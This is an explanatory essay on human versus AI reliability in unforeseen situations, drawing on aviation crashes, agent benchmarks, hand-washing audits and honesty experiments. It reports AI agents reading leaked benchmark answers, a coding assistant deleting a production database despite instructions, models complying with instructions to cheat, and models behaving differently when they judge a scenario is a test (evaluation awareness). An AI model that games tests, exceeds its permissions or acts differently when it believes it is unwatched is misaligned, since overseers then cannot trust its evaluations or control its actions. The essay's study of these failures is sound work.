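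One co-pilot took over and pulled the nose up. The plane climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The speed display on the left side was wrong for only 29 seconds, but 15 seconds after it recovered, a continuous stall warning began. The co-pilot should have lowered the nose, but kept pulling it up. The warning sounded for 54 seconds and stopped just as the captain returned. The speed readings had become invalid again, which silenced the warning even though the plane was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. When the co-pilot finally lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to set it off. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

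The crew noticed the original problem within 11 seconds, when the other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds. But neither co-pilot connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and none of the messages on the fault display identified the cause. BEA points out that, even with the autopilot off, the flight computers would have kept the plane practically level without any nose-up or nose-down input. The co-pilot flying mainly needed to keep the wings level.

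Several of Bainbridge's points apply here. Airline pilots didn't fly by hand at high altitude, so the co-pilots had no practice at the delicate handling it requires. They had trained for stalls only at low altitude and when they expected the warning. They also had to act before they understood what had happened. Surprise made this worse, as it did for the Boeing 747 pilots in the simulator. The investigators, quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, attribute the excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock" of the disconnection. FlightGlobal reports that the investigators thought the lack of training for high-altitude flight had amplified the problem.

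When BEA studied earlier flights that had lost reliable speed readings while cruising, it found that those crews had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, which makes it harder to blame the crash on one unusually poor pilot. Their reaction was understandable, since moderate turbulence could set the warning off briefly with no real danger. The crash shows that a crew can spot the problem and still lose a plane that was flyable when they took over. But the earlier crews kept control of their planes, so it doesn't show that pilots usually fail at such a handover.

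### When everyone asks for help at once

Remote assistants for driverless cars avoid the vigilance problem because each of them gets a steady flow of requests from many cars instead of watching a screen on which nothing happens. The drawback is that there are far fewer assistants than cars.

The average number of busy assistants is the number of cars, multiplied by how often each one asks for help and how long each request takes. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each of which asks for help once every ten hours and needs two minutes of an assistant's time. The fleet makes 100 requests an hour, which take 200 minutes to answer, so about 3 assistants are busy on average. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than ten will need help at once less than 0.1% of the time, so ten assistants would seem to be plenty.

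Now suppose that something affects the whole city, as the San Francisco blackout did, and each car sends six requests an hour. Answering all 6,000 requests would take 200 assistants. The ten on duty can answer 300 an hour, or 5%. If the scenes are also confusing enough that each request takes four minutes, they can answer only 150.

The company's ordinary record might show that an assistant answered almost every request within seconds for years, but that would be good evidence only about cars that get stuck one at a time. Hiring 200 assistants to wait for a blackout would be expensive, and most of them would have nothing to do, which brings back the problems with skill and attention that Bainbridge described. It is probably better to make the cars need less help, or to make sure they can wait somewhere out of the way when no one answers. Bainbridge similarly recommended that industrial plants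 shut down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap, though an aircraft in flight can't do this.

### Taking over and being in control

Crashes like Air France 447, often cited as evidence that people are unreliable in emergencies, are evidence of how people perform when they take over from a machine, which is a different job from controlling something continuously. Bainbridge described the difference as a paradox, in which automation gives the operator a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone already running the process.

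People and machines also face different cases, because a machine usually hands over when it can't cope, which leaves the person with the hardest problems. Suppose a machine deals with 990 of 1,000 emergencies and hands over the other ten, and people fail in five of those. The machine appears to have a perfect record and people appear to fail half the time, even though the machine couldn't handle any of those ten and nobody knows how people would have done in the other 990.

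People who had been in control throughout might have failed in only three of the ten, because they would have been in practice and known what was going on. Whether they would have been safer overall depends on how often they would have failed in the other 990, which the handover record doesn't show. If they had failed in 20 of those, their total would be 23 failures, against 5 for the machine and its supervisor, but if they had failed in only one, it would be 4.

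An experiment could separate these effects by giving the same failures to pilots flying by hand and to pilots watching an autopilot. The pilots flying by hand would probably handle the failures better, but over a long flight they would also get tired and make mistakes that an autopilot wouldn't.

The roles can also be reversed, with the machine supervising a person who stays in control. Automatic emergency braking and the F-16's ground-collision system work this way. The arrangement avoids the boredom that sets in when a person monitors a machine for half an hour, and it keeps the driver or pilot in practice. Because the machine is the backup in these systems, their good results aren't evidence that the same drivers and pilots could back up a machine.

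## How do AI models cope with situations unlike their training?

The F-16's ground-collision system follows a rule that engineers wrote, whereas a learned model gets its rule from examples. Learned models include those that driverless cars use to recognise objects and the language models behind chatbots. Nobody can read the whole of a learned rule, so it is hard to predict what a model will do with something missing from its examples.

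*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic-sign recognition to illustrate the problem. A car built for Europe may meet a Chinese sign, which lies outside its operating domain, or a European sign so rare that it appeared in only a few training images. It may even fail on a sign that the images did cover, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model never learned that sign. The overall score would not reveal this failure, just as Waymo's crash rate reveals almost nothing about how its cars handle a closed lane.

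The probability of each kind of input, *p*(*x*), can also change while the probability of each answer given the input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It happens, for example, when a model trained on daytime camera images is used at night, since the images look different but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. Fog can also cause covariate shift, as can a loose camera mount that vibrates, or one piece of software that works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit.

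In unfamiliar conditions, a model's performance can collapse rather than decline gradually, because the model may rely on a shortcut that works only in familiar ones. Suppose a model detects pedestrians largely by their shadows. This nearly always works in daytime images, so training does not discourage it. After sunset the shadows disappear, and the model may miss most of the people in the road despite an excellent test score. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer that an AI system reaches by unsound reasoning as a failure, which makes sense here because the model's answers stay correct only while the shortcut works. A new driver also sees less well at night, but has spent years recognising people in the dark before driving.

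### Why confidence may stay high

One might hope that a model would at least become less confident when it meets something strange. Koopman's car, trained only on dry and wet roads, shows why it may not. Suppose its software learns to tell the two apart by how much light they reflect, on a scale where every road in the training data falls between 2 and 8. Training produces the formula

probability that the road is wet = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2(*x* − 5))),

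where *x* is the reflectivity. A road at 5 gets a probability of 50%, one at 6 gets 88%, and one at 8 gets 99.8%. Then the car reaches a sheet of ice with a reflectivity of 12. According to the formula, the road is wet with a probability of more than 99.9999%.

The formula measures how far a road is past the boundary of 5 on the wet side, and the ice is further past it than any wet road in the training data. The software also has only two possible answers, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so it can't assign any probability to "something else". Real image models use far more than one measurement, but they commonly turn their scores into probabilities in a similar way. An unfamiliar road doesn't always produce high confidence, since one with a reflectivity of 5 would get 50%, but the probability doesn't measure how familiar the road is.

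Engineers can add a separate check, which Hodge and colleagues call out-of-distribution detection, for situations unlike the training data. Here it could flag any road with a reflectivity below 2 or above 8. It would catch the sheet of ice, but it would miss a patch of ice with a reflectivity of 6, because the software doesn't measure whatever makes that patch unusual. A stricter check would catch more strange roads but also flag more ordinary ones by mistake, the same trade-off designers of automatic brakes face.

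Language models can also state their confidence in words. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2024 in which these statements clustered between 80% and 100% however accurate the answers were. This may be partly because developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 5% chance of being right still scores better on average than "I don't know". If each wrong answer lost *k* points, guessing would raise the average score only when *p* > *k*(1 − *p*), or *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*), where *p* is the probability of being right. With a penalty of nine points, a model would do best to answer only when it was more than 90% sure.

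The 2024 finding no longer describes the best models. Rabanser and colleagues asked AI agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Older models' ratings were often far too high, but those of recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were much closer to their actual success rates. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on one of the two tests. However, the ratings were a somewhat worse guide on hard tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

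### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Some tests try to measure directly how people and models handle novelty. One of them, ARC-AGI-2, is a set of visual puzzles designed so that familiarity doesn't help. Some people could solve essentially every puzzle, while the best models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. Margondai and colleagues conclude from results like these that people keep a decisive advantage on genuinely new problems.

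That conclusion was out of date by the autumn of 2026, at least for puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series, puts the player in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on a different harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

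The standard harness is better for comparing models because it is the same for all of them. But the 37-point difference shows that the surrounding software can matter as much as the model. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested, and that engineers should retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, tool or model changes. On that view, neither score is good evidence about a product that uses the same model with different software.

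In ARC-AGI-2, only 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded, even though nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. The finding that people can solve these puzzles may therefore describe what a group can do collectively, whereas a single person facing an emergency has only one attempt.

The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that models can handle some novelty, but a new environment can still present a familiar kind of task. Developers now know that models will face puzzles of this sort and can prepare them to explore, form a guess about the rules and test it. That skill might carry over to real surprises, especially where a wrong guess does little harm. A bad move in ARC-AGI-3 usually loses some time and does no irreversible harm in the world. The test has no stakes or time pressure comparable to those faced by the crew of US Airways flight 1549, who could not try for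 a runway and then change their minds.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents on two sets of more ordinary tasks, and measured much more than whether the agents succeeded. They built the agents from 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. The agent's answer must match the correct one exactly, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark*. When GAIA came out in 2023, people answered 92% of its questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change or cancel bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues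 used only the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also rewrote each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. The results went into twelve metrics:

| Property | What the metrics compare or count |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure across runs; the kinds of action taken; the order of those actions; cost and time |
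| Robustness | Success with failing tools; with changed data formats and tool interfaces; with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Average confidence against the success rate (calibration); confidence in successes against confidence in failures (discrimination); the squared error of the confidence ratings (Brier score) |
| Safety | The share of tasks without a broken rule; the severity of the violations |

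The outcome-consistency score, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, drops quickly when results vary. Suppose an airline's AI agent handles the same refund request five times, and approving it is correct. If it approves four times and refuses once, *p* is 0.8 and the score is 0.6² = 0.36. With three approvals and two refusals, the score is 0.2² = 0.04. One odd result in five therefore lowers the score by nearly two-thirds. That penalty is severe, but a customer whose refund depends on chance would probably find it fair.

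Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier version of the study mistakenly used a harsher formula. It estimated variance in a way that gave any task with mixed outcomes a negative result, which it then rounded up to zero. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, used that formula to give the first 14 models outcome-consistency scores of 30% to 75%, so those scores are not comparable with the current ones.

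With the corrected formula, the 15 agents' average scores across both tests range from 0.55 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 scores 0.83 on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. A task loses 0.64 if one run differs from the other four and 0.96 if the runs split three to two, so a score of 0.83 over 26 tasks means that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on about five to seven of them.

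This happened even though the researchers had turned off random choice wherever the model's settings allowed it. The remaining variation came partly from tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic, which depend on such things as how many other users the computer is serving. A mechanical brake or a simple formula has the consistency that is supposed to be the great advantage of machines over people, but AI agents of this kind have it only in part. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, possibly because they can find more ways to approach a task.

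Agents were better at repeating the same kinds of action than at repeating them in the same order. The order can matter even when every run succeeds. For example, an agent might sometimes charge a customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes afterwards. It will usually complete the sale either way, but if something interrupts it between the two steps, a customer whose card was charged first will have paid without receiving anything.

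### Which tasks should the agent hand over?

An agent that fails one task in five could still be dependable if it handed the tasks it would fail to a person. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that it can identify them. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one. Its confidence is right on average, but a supervisor can't use it to choose which tasks to check.

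Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence helps a supervisor tell which tasks it will fail. It is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. If the agent in the example had perfect discrimination, a person who took over the 20 tasks with the lowest confidence would catch all 20 failures. If its discrimination were no better than chance, they would catch about four, and the agent would still fail about one in five of the 80 tasks left to it.

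Across both tests, the most accurate of the 15 agents succeeded 80.0% of the time, but its discrimination score was only 0.54, compared with a best score of 0.75. Discrimination has generally improved in newer models on τ-bench, but it has not noticeably improved on GAIA, where some of the newest models have become worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that success is easier to predict in customer service, where the agent has a limited set of actions and the customer's replies may reveal whether things are going well. Open-ended web searches offer fewer such clues.

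This matters in unforeseen situations because the usual plan is for the machine to detect when it has reached its limits and request help. Waymo's cars do this, and the previous difficulty was that too many of them requested help at once. An agent with poor discrimination may instead fail to request help when it should. The ratings in this study came from the agents themselves, so a separate monitor might do better. The agents also gave the ratings after they had finished, and a warning at that point would be too late in an emergency.

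### Broken tools and reworded requests

Most of the agents succeeded nearly as often as usual when tools failed or data arrived in a new format. Rewording their instructions often lowered the success rate more. Averaged over both tests, the success rate with reworded instructions was between 76% and 96% of the usual rate, depending on the agent.

AI agents can handle a crashed server better than a change from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", even though the crash seems like the bigger disturbance. Developers can anticipate server errors, and an agent has a standard response to them, which is to try again or use something else. A reworded request produces no error message, so the agent treats it as an ordinary request and may misread it.

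Performance suffered mostly on GAIA. An agent in τ-bench can take only a few actions, so it will often choose the right one even if it slightly misreads the request. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can send the agent to different websites, and each later step builds on the first mistake. A company that tested an agent only on narrow, structured work could easily overestimate how well it would do with more freedom.

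Deployed agents will also face a much wider range of disturbances than these. Rabanser and colleagues say they left out larger changes, such as a company moving its records to a new database structure or a supplier replacing its software interface.

### How small are the gains?

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. The τ-bench scores of an early model and two recent ones give an idea of the size of these gains. The scores come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and from the page on GPT-5.5.

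| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 59 percentage points and reliability by only 0.19. More than four-fifths of the increase in reliability came from predictability. Consistency improved a little, and robustness didn't improve.

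However, the comparison understates the gains in reliability, because reliability started much closer to its maximum. Claude 3 Haiku failed nearly four in five tasks but still scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, since a model that reliably fails is consistent. It is fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score each measure closed. Accuracy started at 20.5% and closed about 74% of its gap, while reliability closed a little over 60%. Reliability on τ-bench therefore lags behind accuracy by much less than in the raw numbers.

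Reliability lags behind accuracy more clearly on GAIA. GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 62.8% and a reliability of 0.79, according to Princeton University's *Agent*. Princeton's averages for the two tests imply that Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of about 13% and a reliability of about 0.68. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy closed about 57% of the gap to a perfect score, while reliability closed only about a third. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. These results support the main conclusion for open-ended work, which resembles unforeseen situations more closely than airline refunds do.

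The researchers name three ways they might be wrong. First, their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. Second, reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy but may still be improving fast, since a straight line through their first results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt that progress will stay linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Third, and most importantly, reliability in their sense would stop mattering if accuracy became high enough, because a model that never fails is automatically consistent.

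The success rate an agent needs depends on the job. For unsupervised work where mistakes are serious, Rabanser and colleagues suggest a rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. GPT-5.5 failed about one τ-bench task in five, so its failure rate would have to fall by a factor of at least 200 to reach that range. The threshold is a judgement, and a person in the same job might not meet it either. Nobody gave the same 26 customer requests to human airline staff five times each, so we can't tell from the study whether the agents are less reliable than people.

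High reliability is harder to achieve on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a task-ending mistake in every minute of work, and completes half of all tasks that would take a person an hour. It would complete 80% of 19-minute tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis that found a similar pattern in real results. However, the chance of a mistake surely varies within a task, and an agent that can correct its mistakes would do better. In a 2025 test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business, every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop of failures and never recovered.

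Newer models might perform differently. The latest models in Princeton's tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The tracker doesn't include Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-6 Astra, so nobody knows yet whether consistency has improved as much as scores on ARC-AGI-3. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness for each test, and the two scores for GPT-6 Astra suggest that a different harness could change the results substantially.

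### From simulated customers to real ones

Several features of these tests could make agents look better than they would be in use. While checking its own software, the Princeton team found that agents could access a file containing the answers to the GAIA questions. Some agents also went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. An agent that looks up an answer hasn't coped with an unfamiliar question, but you can't tell that from the score alone. The folder names also included the name of the test, which matters if models behave differently when they recognise one. The team removed the answers and the test's name, and blocked the common online copies.

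Simulations can also misrepresent how an agent would behave at work. The customer in τ-bench is a computer program, and a wrong refund costs nobody anything. An agent that treats the exchange as a game might take risks it would avoid with a real customer, or it might be more careful because the exchange looks like a test. A person who plays a reckless general in a board game isn't necessarily reckless, and the same caution applies to a model playing a part. But an agent also deals with real customers only through text and tools, so a realistic simulation may be almost the same task for it. Results should count for more the closer a simulation comes to the messages, tools and permissions the agent will have at work.

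An AI agent can break rules much less often without its violations becoming much milder. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of the τ-bench tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in only 6%. The researchers scored the worst violation in each of those tasks as 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high, and the average fell only from 0.7 to 0.6. The typical mistake was a wrong charge or refund, which a company can usually reverse. Another language model judged the violations, and GPT-5.5 had so few that its average is very uncertain.

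Real agents have already made mistakes that were much harder to reverse. In July 2025, the software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. After Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023, users found it became erratic in long conversations, and in one it tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations, narrowing the chatbot's operating domain much as Waymo did for its cars by taking them off freeways.

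Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have exposed the weakness behind the Replit failure before release, for instance by testing whether the agent still obeyed a reworded instruction not to touch the database. They may be right, but such a test is easier to think of in hindsight. A tester would have had to think of giving the agent both a database it could delete and a situation in which deleting it looked useful.

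## Do people and machines behave the same when nobody is watching?

Pilots in a simulator know that an instructor is grading them, and researchers who test an AI agent record everything it does. Both the pilots and the agent might behave differently when nobody is watching. The observation effect is *w* − *u*, where *w* is the rate at which a person or machine acts acceptably when watched, and *u* is the rate in the same situations when not watched.

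Researchers can measure *w* by watching. To measure *u*, they can disguise the observer, use a device to count, or infer from a group's totals what its members did in private. These methods all have problems, but *u* is usually the rate that matters. Suppose auditors watch a hospital ward 1% of the time, and staff wash their hands when they should on 90% of occasions when watched and 50% when not. The auditors will report 90%, but the true rate is 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 50% = 50.4%.

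### Hand-washing in hospitals

Hand-washing is a good subject for this research because staff know the rule, washing takes seconds, and many hospitals already send auditors to count how often it happens. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley and colleagues (2014) used an electronic system to record every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units for eight months and to track the auditors' movements.

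| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight of the auditor at the same time | 1.48 |
| One to five minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| The same dispensers a week earlier | 1.07 |

Staff used the dispensers 2.5 to 3.5 times as often when an auditor could see them, depending on the comparison. Auditors coming at busy times can't explain the difference, because the dispensers out of their sight would have been busy too. Auditors choosing busy corridors can't explain it either, because the same dispensers would have been busy the week before. The figure for the minutes before the auditors arrived also makes both explanations unlikely.

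But these counts of washing don't include how often staff should have washed. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* describes a study that estimated this from the needs of a standard patient, but real patients' needs varied widely. An intensive care unit in São Paulo used infrared sensors to detect occasions when staff should wash. According to *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, human observers found that staff washed on 64.7% of occasions, while sensors running at the same time recorded 70.6%. When no observer was present, the sensors recorded 40.3%.

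The observation effect is therefore 24 percentage points using the human observers' figure, or 30 using the sensors'. The 30 is the better estimate because the same device made both measurements. But the sensors ran around the clock, so the unwatched figure includes nights, when the work and staffing may differ. If staff knew about the sensors, they may also never have felt entirely unwatched, and the true unwatched rate could be below 40%.

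Disguising the auditors works only for a while. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, hospital staff described a nurse who saw auditors arrive and went to warn colleagues in an intensive care room to wash their hands. Some hospitals recruited unfamiliar students as auditors, but staff worked out what they were doing within about a month.

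The effect of being watched varies too much for a hospital to correct its audit results by subtracting 30 points. Srigley and colleagues found no significant change inside patients' rooms. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found that the effect was short-lived on ordinary wards and depended on the time and the auditor's location. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists three influences on its size: how many occasions there are for washing, how low compliance is to begin with, and how easy it is to comply.

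The nurses and doctors in these studies knew how to wash their hands, since they did it when an auditor appeared. Their lapses differ from those of the surprised Boeing 747 pilots, who had trouble recognising the problem. The figures don't show whether the auditor reminded staff to wash or made them worry about a bad report. A sign by the door might also remind them, but it wouldn't do much for someone who washes only to avoid a bad report.

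### A die roll that nobody else sees

People gain very little from forgetting to wash their hands. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) tested what people do in private when they could profit by lying. Participants rolled a die where nobody else could see it and reported the number. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, and a 6 earned nothing. Nobody could identify individual liars, but an honest group would report each number about a sixth of the time, so too many fives and too few sixes would show that some members lied.

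*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. The average result was 0.234 on a scale where 0 means a group earned what honest people would have earned and 1 means everyone claimed the highest payment. On a die that pays its number in dollars, honest reports would earn $3.50 on average and always claiming a six would earn $6, so a group at 0.234 would earn about $4.09. On average, people passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the amount at stake from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference.

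Some people must be lying without claiming as much as they could, presumably because a 5 looks more honest than a 6. In nearly all the experiments with six outcomes, people reported the second-best number more often than the 17% expected by chance. If this average came from 23% of people always claiming the maximum while everyone else was honest, the second-best number would make up only about 13% of reports, because only the honest 77% would ever report it.

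Abeler and colleagues tested the idea that people care about looking honest even when nobody can catch them. Participants drew a chip worth £4 or £10 from an envelope in private and reported what they had drawn. In one version 10% of the chips were worth £10, and in the other 60% were. The researchers chose the group sizes so that about 131 people in each version should have drawn £4:

| | 10% of chips worth £10 | 60% of chips worth £10 |
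|---|---|---|
| Participants | 146 | 328 |
| Expected to draw £4 | 131 | 131 |
| Reported £4 | 80 | 43 |
| Estimated share of £4 draws reported as £10 | 39% | 67% |

The estimates assume that nobody who drew £10 reported £4. Falsely claiming £10 earned the same extra £6 in both versions, but far more people did it when most of the chips were worth £10, which made such a claim less suspicious. People exaggerated significantly less in another experiment, where a computer made the draw and the researchers could see the true result, although they couldn't connect it to a named person. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Only the wish to be honest can be relied on in private, but it seems fairly strong.

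These results count against the view that people behave well only because somebody might find out. But they are weak evidence about emergencies, because participants in a laboratory have plenty of time and nothing to be afraid of.

### Would robots keep the laws of war better than soldiers?

Soldiers in combat are often frightened or angry, and sometimes nobody outside their unit sees what they do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war more consistently than people, though not perfectly.

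His argument starts with a survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq, which the Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006. About 10% said that they had mistreated noncombatants, meaning that they had damaged property or hit or kicked someone when it wasn't necessary. Those who were very angry were about twice as likely to have done so. Other answers were also worrying:

| | Soldiers | Marines |
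|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Arkin then gives six reasons why a robot might behave better:

1. It doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. A soldier who waits may die.
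2. It could eventually have better sensors than a person, such as radar that works through walls.
3. It needn't have emotions such as fear and anger, which cloud soldiers' judgement.
4. It needn't ignore evidence that contradicts what it expects. People under stress do this, which may be part of the reason that an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
5. It could combine information from many sources faster than a person can before it fires.
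6. It could watch the soldiers it works with and report their violations, and its presence alone might prevent some.

The survey is good evidence that soldiers often fall short, and if some of them concealed what they had done, the true figures are worse. But it can't show that robots would do better, because those robots did not exist. Arkin admits that it is too early to know whether the project will succeed. The problems he calls daunting include turning the laws of war into rules a computer can apply, telling civilians from combatants, and deciding who is responsible when a robot kills.

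Opponents of autonomous weapons usually start from these problems. A robot that never panics but can't tell a shovel from a rifle will consistently kill farmers. Most of Arkin's six reasons suggest the machine's decisions will be less noisy, but mistaking civilians for combatants is partly a matter of bias, which a lack of fear doesn't correct.

Emotions can also restrain people. Arkin himself cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have disputed these numbers, but if they are even roughly right, a designer who builds a machine without a soldier's rage may also leave out a strong reluctance to kill.

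His sixth reason survives most of these objections, because a robot doesn't need a weapon to be a witness.

 

About half of the soldiers and Marines in the survey would not commit to reporting a comrade, so a camera that always reports would greatly raise the chance of getting caught. The hand-washing studies suggest this would change behaviour, though perhaps only within the camera's view.

### Machines that cheat when told to

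A soldier can also refuse an unlawful order, and it isn't obvious that a machine would. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models respond to dishonest instructions, though with much less at stake. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else who would report die rolls on their behalf, with higher reports earning more money. They gave the instructions to 975 other people and four language models, and paid the people extra for complying.

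Both people and models nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest, but people were less likely than models to obey instructions to cheat as much as possible. In this die-roll experiment and a similar one about declaring income for tax, people obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat, and many reported honestly instead, even though it cost them money. The models obeyed about 95% of them in the die-roll experiment and 60% in the tax one. The gap remained when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for machines and gave machines the ones meant for people, so the wording doesn't explain it.

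About 15% of the people who wrote die-roll instructions said they wanted full cheating. Out of 100 instruction writers, human agents would therefore cheat fully for about four to six, and the models for about 14. The models' conduct depended almost entirely on who gave the instructions, whereas some of the human agents acted as a check on a dishonest employer.

Delegating to a machine can also make it easier for people to cheat. In another experiment, 95% of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. When they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each number, about 75% chose honest rules. When they could instead set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague goal lets people profit from cheating without telling anyone to cheat.

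The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are all old now, and newer ones may refuse more often. Warnings against dishonesty reduced the cheating. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, was the most effective, while a general reminder about fairness and integrity did less. Such a specific ban is hard to rely on in an unforeseen situation, because somebody has to foresee the kind of cheating to forbid it.

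The absence of fear and revenge in Arkin's robots is therefore only part of what matters. A robot whose software makes it follow the laws of war is as lawful as the people who control that software. Human refusal is not a dependable safeguard either, since soldiers have carried out many unlawful orders, and a soldier who refuses one risks far more than someone who gives up a small payment in an experiment.

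### Can a machine tell that it is being tested?

Automatic brakes act the same way whether or not an inspector is in the car, because nothing they measure depends on the inspector's presence. In general, being watched doesn't change a machine's behavior if its inputs are the same either way. This is an advantage over a nurse or a soldier, whose behavior can change when someone is watching.

Designers can remove that advantage by programming a machine to behave differently during tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and fully ran the pollution controls only during them. The software used a rule based on inputs that differed between the laboratory and the road, without a person's awareness of being watched.

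A language model may pick up such a rule without anyone writing it. Its training text includes a lot about tests, including tests of AI models. The messages it receives in a test may also contain clues, such as a scenario that is too tidy or a folder named after the test, like the one the Princeton team had to rename. An AI model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. It requires only that the model's behaviour can depend on those clues, not that the model has feelings about being watched.

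Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 10% of the tasks it classifies as real. If it classifies 80% of tests correctly, testers will see it misbehave in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% of tests. If it misclassifies 5% of real tasks as tests, it will misbehave in about 9.6% of real tasks. If a newer version classifies 99% of tests correctly and is otherwise the same, the rate in tests will fall to 1.1%. Testers may conclude that the model has become safer, although the rate in real tasks is still about 9.6%.

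There is some evidence that models behave differently when nobody is watching. Anthropic has reported that one of its models misbehaved more often in a test scenario when it said the scenario was real than when it said it was being tested. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure the effect of observation, because all of the runs were tests and were grouped by the model's own statements. Whatever led the model to doubt the scenario in some runs might also have made it more cautious. A better experiment would randomly vary the clues that the scenario is a test and compare the results.

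### What happened in 122 runs of a hacking test

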